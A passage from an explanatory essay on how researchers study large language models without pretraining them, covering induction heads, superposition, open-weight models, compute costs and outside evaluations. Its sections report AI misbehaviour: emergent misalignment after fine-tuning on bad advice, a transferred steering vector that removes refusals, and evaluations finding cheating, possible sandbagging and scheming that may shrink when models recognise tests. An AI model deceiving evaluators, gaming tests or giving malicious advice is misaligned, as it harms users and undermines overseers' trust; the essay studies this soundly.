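| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from the small models and saw in-context learning decline. For large models, they relied mainly on correlations and on how smoothly the results continued from small models to large ones.

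The claim about large models has not held up well for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads do a bit of both, so earlier experiments that removed induction heads also damaged the function-vector mechanism. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy severely. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

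Someone who had studied only the smallest model would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger ones. But Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the choice of measure, not to model size. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. The original finding may thus be correct for that measure but not for what many people mean by in-context learning. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so the simpler mechanism may help the model learn the other one.

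Later work suggests that findings about how induction heads form carry over between model sizes better than findings about how much they matter. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) shows that batch size and context length predict when the heads form, regardless of model size. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory for a simplified two-layer transformer, in which the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

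*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studied a simpler kind of head, which attends to the previous token, in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained from several random seeds. These heads developed similarly in every model, earlier and more strongly in the larger ones, but their position in the network was less consistent.

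The importance of induction heads depends on the task as well as the model. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial sequences with hidden patterns. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that even simple copying depends on more than attention. In eight small models, disabling the feed-forward block (which processes each token separately) in the same layer as the top induction head did at least as much damage as removing that head.

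Architecture may be a greater obstacle than size to applying findings from small models to other models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that models that gain layers during training, or run the same layers repeatedly, depend more on induction heads than standard models do. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examined three mechanisms in six models and found that attention type predicted the mechanisms' structure better than parameter count did. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share stored information to save memory, each mechanism was concentrated in one or two heads.

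A result in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) seems hard to reconcile with this. In its grouped-query models, removing a single head changed at most 20% of answers, compared with 43–63% in models with the older design. But both papers warn against assuming that results from one design hold for the other. A group on a small budget can at least choose a small model with the same type of attention as the large one it wants to understand.

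### Superposition

Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) investigated whether this happens because a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions to store them in, which the paper calls superposition.

In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

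Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each of its neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two features. The network sets negative values to zero and can subtract a small amount to suppress the 0.31. This works as long as few features are active together. If each feature is independently absent 90% of the time, an active feature is the only one active in 0.9⁴ = 66% of cases. If each is absent half the time, the share falls to 6%.

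The experiment showed that superposition can occur, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". To find superposed features in real models, researchers at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Bricken and colleagues (2023) applied them to a one-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product, using up to 34 million directions. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

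We would expect these results if large models use superposition, and the bridge experiment shows that at least some of the directions affect behaviour. But the results don't show that the model computes with exactly these features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) adds evidence from scaling. When its version of the toy network stored many features in superposition, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the network's width, and the paper reports the same relationship in public language models.

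Elhage and colleagues assumed that each feature corresponds to one direction in a model's activations, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers on a helix, which spans several directions. Toy networks built on that assumption may miss some of the structure in real models.

### Experiments on synthetic data

Like the toy network's five invented features and modular addition, the data in Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's series *Physics of Language Models* is artificial, but the series uses it to study language models more broadly. In Part 3.1 (2023), he and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about some of those people and tested them on the others. If each biography had appeared in only one wording, the models could memorise it but could not answer questions about it, however they were fine-tuned. They could answer when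 the wording and sentence order had been varied during pretraining. This would be hard to establish with web text, because nobody knows how many different wordings of each fact appear on the web.

Allen-Zhu explains his preference for synthetic data in Part 4.1 (2025), which compares architectures. A typical academic run on real text might train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which would take four H100s about six days. He argues that noise often dominates the results at this scale. Synthetic tasks isolate one ability at a time and supply unlimited clean data, so differences between architectures show up in small models. In the Tencent experiments, only seven of the 19 modifications differed reliably from the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, which supports his point about noise.

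One objection to synthetic tasks is that they leave out what matters. Web text mixes subjects and contains errors and repetition, and users expect a model to handle tasks that nobody specified in advance. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* lists similar differences as reasons why findings from small algorithmic tasks don't apply directly to language models. An architecture might also do well on a puzzle only because it suits that puzzle.

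Allen-Zhu replies with an analogy from physics, where experiments in idealised conditions such as a vacuum reveal laws that everyday conditions obscure. His main proposal is a small added layer that mixes information from neighbouring tokens, and it also helped when he tested it on real text.

The analogy is only partly convincing, because physicists can calculate how air resistance changes a fall, while no comparable theory predicts how web text changes a result from synthetic data. The check on real text in Part 4.1 is better evidence, but it used academic-scale runs, and he had turned to synthetic data because of the noise in such runs. The objection applies less to the biographies experiment, because it identifies a cause of failure and yields a prediction that others can test on real documents.

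### Steering a large model with a small one

The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* says it is uncertain whether techniques from smaller models will work on frontier systems. Another 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, notes that an intervention that steers one model may fail in another. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between models by moving directions from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B.

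The researchers first recorded the activations of a smaller and a larger model on the same text and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from the smaller model's activations to the larger one's. For base models, they used ten million tokens. They then found "steering vectors" in the smaller model, each the difference between that model's average activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmless and harmful requests. Finally, they applied the map to each vector and added the result to the larger model's activations at various strengths.

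A vector that stops the small model from refusing harmful requests had the same effect on the large model as a vector found directly in the large model. Transfer from the large model to the small one also worked. The evidence is fairly thin, with an average of 15 responses at each strength and another language model as the judge.

A second test used multiple-choice questions about a model's dispositions. For each question, Bello and colleagues measured how strongly the 9-billion-parameter model preferred one answer, once with its own steering vector and once with the transferred one. They describe the correlation between the two sets of scores as high on most tasks, and show it in plots without giving numbers in the text. The correlation probably overstates how well the transfer worked, because both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions and would correlate even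 if neither vector had any effect.

The two models also share a tokenizer and an architecture family, and the larger has only about three and a half times as many parameters. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. They also mention concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who got mixed or negative results with linear maps of this kind. Fitting the map requires the large model's activations, so the method can't be used to study a model whose weights are secret. A group that can run the large model could look for the direction there directly.

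## Experiments on models whose weights are public

Bello and colleagues did not have to train the two Gemma models they studied, because Google had already trained them and published the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can study such models, however much they cost to train. The sceptic's third premise, that studying a phenomenon requires training the model that shows it, is often false. How much a group can learn depends on what the developer has released and whether the group can run the model at all.

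### What each kind of release permits

Users of a closed model see only what it writes. With the weights, a researcher can also read the model's activations, overwrite them while it runs, edit its parameters or fine-tune it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with Llama 3.1 8B. Setting three neurons in one layer to a high value made the model invert its output, for instance writing "lie" instead of "truth".

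A finished model's weights can reveal how it produces an answer, but they are poor evidence of how training produced the behaviour. Researchers can learn more about that by searching the training data for a particular text and by testing successive checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) used checkpoints to find the order in which a model learned to use factual knowledge in different tasks, which tests of the finished model could not have revealed. The model could complete sentences about facts after 70,000 training steps, answer open questions after 85,000 and handle multiple-choice questions after 99,000. It became competent at judging whether a statement was true only in the third stage of pretraining.

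Such dates narrow down the possible causes without identifying one. To test a suspected cause, a researcher can continue training from an earlier checkpoint with different data, as in the OLMo 2 example. But developers of open-weight models often withhold both the training data and the checkpoints.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. If they were years behind, they would be of limited use for studying frontier behaviour. Epoch measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later,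 scored 158.2.

The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the post warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve degraded versions.

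Even an eight-month lag is short compared with a PhD, so most abilities of today's closed models should appear in downloadable ones while academics still want to study them. Some of those abilities are clearly important. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

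### Running and fine-tuning a large model

Memory is usually the first obstacle. In the 16-bit format that researchers commonly use, each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, which would fill ten H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Mixture-of-experts models need as much memory as other models with the same total number of parameters, because any parameter may be needed for the next token.

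Fine-tuning every parameter takes about eight times as much memory as storing the weights. In a common set-up, each parameter needs two bytes for its value, two for the gradient (the direction in which to adjust it) and twelve for the optimizer's records. This gives the following minimum numbers of H100s, without the working memory for the text itself:

| Parameters | Run at 16 bits | Run at 4 bits | Fine-tune every parameter |
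|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 billion | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| 400 billion | 10 | 3 | 80 |
| 1 trillion | 25 | 7 | 200 |

The leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and the largest have about a trillion. A group with four H100s could therefore run some of them in compressed form but could not fully fine-tune any.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to each weight matrix. A full update to a d × d matrix contains d² numbers. LoRA writes the update as the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, which together contain only 2 × d × r numbers. When d is 4,096 and the rank r is 32, that is about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6%. The optimizer stores extra data only for these numbers, so fine-tuning needs little more memory than running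 the model, apart from what it uses to store intermediate results.

A trillion-parameter model with 4-bit weights might just fit on a machine with eight H100s when fine-tuned with LoRA. At the September 2026 median of $3.39 per GPU-hour, that machine would cost about $27 an hour, or $2,700 for a hundred hours. This is affordable for a short experiment but not for a year of daily use. Compressing the weights to 4 bits may also alter the behaviour under study.

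Many questions don't require a model of this size. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models that were at most a year old.

### Sharing one copy of a model

Researchers often study models much weaker than those available to them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 papers on the internal workings of language models and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. Stronger open models already existed, but researchers probably avoided them because of the hardware and engineering they require.

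The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, addresses this by letting many researchers use the same running copy of a model. An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names the activations to read or change.
2. A program called NNsight records these instructions as a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF's servers, where the model is already in memory.
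3. The servers run the model and carry out the researcher's operations at the right points in the calculation.
4. The researcher receives only the results that the code asked to save.

On an ordinary computing cluster, each researcher would have to reserve GPUs and load a separate copy of the model. Petals, an earlier system, spread a model over volunteers' computers, but it had to send activations back to the user for every custom change, which was slow. NDIF keeps the activations on the server and also lets users calculate gradients and train small additions to a model.

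The US National Science Foundation funded NDIF with $9 million, according to *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, published by the supercomputing centre NCSA. NDIF uses NCSA's DeltaAI cluster. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 among the available models, and NDIF offers to load others on demand, including checkpoints. That Llama model dates from 2024, so a researcher who needs a leading model of 2026 depends on NDIF being able to load it.

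Other shared services mainly provide a model's output. An inference service at Argonne National Laboratory will offer researchers about 35 models, with about 10 loaded at any time and a queue for the rest, according to Globus' *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*.

### Emergent misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment is a good example of what small groups can do with public weights. Betley and colleagues discovered the phenomenon in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming and advocated enslaving humans.

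Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that it does not require insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made it broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

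GPT-4o's weights are not public, but other researchers could look for the same behaviour in models whose weights are. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using LoRA and 4-bit weights. They trained each on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained control models on good advice from the same field.

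Each model then answered eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
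| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

The control models gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, so the effect is not in doubt. The differences between models are less certain. With 240 answers per model, a rate of 25% has a standard error of almost three percentage points. The uncertainty is larger than that, because the answers came from only eight questions and Vetter and colleagues used a single random seed. The table therefore can't establish whether larger models are more susceptible.

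Experiments like these cost little. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used nearly the same LoRA settings and reports that each fine-tuning run took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100 or similar GPU. At $3.39 an hour, a run costs between $1 and $4.50. Even if each of the 24 fine-tuned models in Vetter and colleagues' comparison had taken 75 minutes, the GPU time would have cost about $100. Generating the training data and scoring the answers cost extra.

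Vetter and colleagues recount that Turner and colleagues (2025) also reproduced the phenomenon in much smaller models, with fewer than a billion parameters. Turner and colleagues also produced it with rank-1 LoRA, which trains only 8,192 numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Because such a small adjustment was enough to change the model's character, the model probably already had most of what the change required.

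Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found evidence for that explanation inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on its activations and looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Ten of these strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective corresponded to a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed the misalignment. On this account, the model learned to represent malicious characters during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it act like one.

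Results from reinforcement learning support the same account. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, for incorrect answers, and it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, with far less information than a written example, so the rewards are unlikely to have taught the model a new character. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted what it called a "bad boy" persona.

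Vetter and colleagues repeated the internal analysis on their four public models, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had released. Amplifying a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responded to attempts to unlock an "evil" mode, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Only about a fifth of the features they selected produced misaligned answers when amplified, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

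Vetter and colleagues also tried to find out which pretraining documents had produced these features. The developers had not disclosed the pretraining data, so the team searched a million web documents from an open collection. The strongest matches were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. So the format or the machine-written style must matter as well as the content. Researchers would have to change a model's pretraining data to find out whether such stories created the features.

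The persona account leaves other questions open. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the original model partly determines where the misalignment appears. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation based on superposition, in which training data causes misalignment when its features lie close to toxic ones.

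Experiments on GPT-4o showed that the problem affects a widely used commercial model. OpenAI developed the persona explanation by studying GPT-4o's internals, which only it could access. A university group tested that explanation on public models with 7 to 27 billion parameters from three model families. Experiments on the smallest models showed that the effect does not depend on frontier scale. None of this work required pretraining a new model.

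Repairing a misaligned model also took little data. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 200 harmless examples, which fully suppressed the misalignment on their tests.

### When random rewards improved mathematics scores

Researchers in a field can also draw wrong conclusions when most of them study the same public model. Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, became the usual starting point for academic studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

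Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, and measured its improvement:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
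| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the improvement that correct rewards did. On Llama and OLMo 2 models, however, misleading rewards almost never helped and sometimes did harm.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math had before they trained it. In 65% of its answers it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no means of running the code, and those answers were much more likely to be right. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share to over 95%. The researchers then tested whether the habit affected accuracy by making each model begin its answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python, without any training:

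| Model | Usual prompt | Forced to begin with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

Adding a single sentence to the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B about half as much as training with correct rewards did, but it made the other three models worse, including Qwen2.5-7B, which belongs to the same wider family.

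This leaves the question of how a random reward could strengthen any habit. The algorithm, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and gives answer i an advantage

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where r_i is its reward. A positive advantage makes the tokens in that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. With coin tosses the advantages average out to zero, so one would expect no consistent change.

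Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a safeguard called clipping. To keep updates small, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability in one direction once it has moved too far that way. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token that starts with a probability of 10% can rise to 12% or fall to 8% before clipping takes effect. A token that starts at 90% has a lower limit of 72%, but its upper limit would be 108%, which is impossible, so clipping never restricts its rise. Random pushes therefore tend to make likely tokens even likelier, which strengthens the model's existing habits. When the researchers turned clipping off, the consistent gains disappeared, although individual runs still improved or got worse by chance.

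These results undermined the evidence in many papers that had proposed a new training signal and tested it mainly or only on Qwen models. Shao and colleagues tried two such methods on other models. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. The gains in the original papers may have been real, but a gain on Qwen alone could not show that the model had learned anything from the new signal. A control run with random rewards would have revealed the problem.

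Later researchers questioned the benchmark too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, the presence of test problems in Qwen's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites as evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. In the original experiments, misleading rewards added at most 4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data had been collected, and correct rewards did clearly better. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training activates memorised answers while weakening general reasoning.

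Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a different objection after checking the starting scores in papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argued that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues had themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score depended heavily on the prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it. Some of the apparent learning may therefore have only made up for a poor prompt.

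The difference between Qwen and other model families has also become less clear. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 on strings of random tokens instead of mathematics questions, and assigned the rewards at random. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was very different without the instruction. The paper reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

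The cause is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* finds the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. Shao and colleagues still defend the clipping explanation in their February 2026 revision and advise testing new methods on diverse models.

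Academic labs can afford to follow that advice, since the original study compared ten models, each with at most 8 billion parameters. The contamination question is harder to settle because Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data. Researchers can measure how well Qwen completes test problems, but they can't search its training data for those problems, as they can with OLMo 2.

### Comparing existing models without training any

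Researchers can also treat published models as data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) derives scaling laws from about 100 public models. Ordinary scaling laws require a series of models trained with one recipe, but these models came from many developers and differed widely in how much capability they gained from the same compute.

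Their solution was to place an intermediate step between compute and performance. They summarised each model's benchmark results by a few numbers that represent its general capabilities. With a single such number, S, the relationship has roughly this form:

S = θ × log C + ν

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(βS + α))

C is the training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between model families and describe how efficiently a family converts compute into capability. The constants α and β depend only on the task, so a model from one family can help predict how a model from another will do on it.

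The second formula produces an S-shaped curve. If β is 1 and α is 0, the score is about 2% when S is −4, 12% when S is −2, 50% when S is 0 and 88% when S is 2. Each of these steps in S requires multiplying compute by the same factor, yet most of the improvement comes in the last two steps. On a small test, this could look like a sudden jump. Someone with only the weaker models could estimate the curve from those models' low scores and predict where it will rise.

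Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such curves and were predictable from smaller models. They could also use simpler benchmarks to predict GPT-4's performance on multi-step agent tasks. The study appeared before reasoning models became common, so its curves do not cover the extensive reinforcement learning used to train current ones.

Researchers can predict a model's score without knowing what causes it, but they need to know the cause to give advice about how to train a model. The release-date problem applies here too, because newer families tend to have both newer architectures and training data that more closely resembles the tests, and either could explain a high θ.

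Suppose, for example, that a new architecture has no effect on a test score, while practice on similar questions adds 8 points. If 80% of the models with the new architecture had such practice and 30% of the others did, the new architecture will appear to add 4 points. Collecting more models would only make this wrong estimate more precise. The researcher would have to compare models with similar training data, which is impossible if developers keep the data secret.

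In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) examined whether newer models were ahead mainly because they had already trained on data relevant to the test. As König and colleagues describe the study, the team fine-tuned every model in the sample on such data before comparing them, which should shrink the newer models' lead if earlier training was the main cause. The team concluded that training on the test task was an important reason why newer models seemed to make better use of compute.

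Training on the test task is different from contamination. A developer who adds thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data prepares the model for MMLU even if none of them come from MMLU. Removing exact copies of test questions from the data would not correct for this.

Fine-tuning existing models is far cheaper than pretraining new ones, but König and colleagues note that it measures something different. A model's performance after fine-tuning may depend on how adaptable it is as well as on what it learned in pretraining. They also warn that the effect of a training choice can differ between model families. An average over a hundred public models may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the one recipe a researcher wants to improve.

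## What can be learned about closed frontier models from outside

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and during that time outsiders can study the newest abilities only through the access developers allow. Many questions about a closed model don't require training it, so the sceptic's third premise is false for them. The premise does hold for questions about which part of a frontier training run caused a behaviour, because only the developer can repeat the run with that part changed.

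### Levels of access

| Access | What researchers can do | Questions they can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text queries | Send prompts and read the output | What can the released model do, and how does it behave in a given situation? |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Upload training examples and query the altered model | How does a little more training change its behaviour? |
| Appointed evaluator | Test unreleased models and checkpoints, read private records, question the company | Is the model hiding abilities or cheating? How do its versions differ? |
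| Company staff | Change the data, rewards and parameters | Which part of training caused a behaviour? |

Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning interface to discover emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only OpenAI's staff could search the model's activations for the cause.

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let selected outside organisations test early checkpoints before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how such access helped it evaluate GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Test scores alone could not have settled this, because a model that can't solve a problem may give the same wrong answer as one that pretends it can't. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether anything might make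 METR's results misleading.

Some experiments require control over a model's training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint study with the evaluation group Apollo Research, measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to their task. OpenAI then trained its o3 model to read and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautions that the model may have behaved better partly because it had become more likely to recognise when it was being tested.

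### The price of testing a model

Asking a commercial model a single question costs very little. But many current tests have the model work as an agent, using tools and taking many steps by itself, and these tests have become expensive.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives unusually complete figures. The benchmark contains 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their significance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and may spend up to 72 hours and $300 on it. Testing one model can therefore cost up to

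68 × $300 = $20,400

and testing the five models in the first round could have cost up to $102,000. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once, and the computing cost over $220,000. That would rent four H100s for more than two and a half years at the one-year contract price of $2.35 per GPU per hour.

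The extra attempts also show how much a score depends on the budget. Successful attempts at the three newly solved problems cost $363 to $1,384, so the benchmark's $300 limit would have stopped all of them. Luck matters too, since GPT-6 Astra solved two of these problems in only one of three attempts each. If a model has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, researchers need eight attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Eight attempts at all 68 problems could cost $163,200, even with the $300 limit.

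University researchers have run a large evaluation of AI agents for about $40,000. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs, at less than $2 each, with nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that testing one agent on eight of these benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in fees to model providers.

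A group can afford one run at the median price of $800, but a controlled comparison needs many. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Testing nine models with three scaffolds, five times per combination, would take 135 runs and cost about $108,000. Few groups can pay for that, so the published data have gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a later version of the leaderboard with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and finds that only nine models appear on every benchmark. It attributes the missing combinations to the cost of agent evaluations. When strong models run mostly with one scaffold and weak ones with another, researchers can't tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

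### What outsiders have established

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known outside measurement of frontier models. METR gives a model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, then finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the sixtyfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

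The method becomes unreliable when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because there are too few failures to show where its success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive, partly because someone must find out how long each one takes a skilled person.

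A long time horizon on METR's tasks does not show that a model can do research, because those tasks have answers that can be scored. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested research ability more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished conference papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the original papers' authors to review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model have changed in character. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, and separate credit for GPUs.

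The agents did all the engineering without help, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. But they made little progress on the research questions, and the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. Both agents left more than half of their model budgets unspent.

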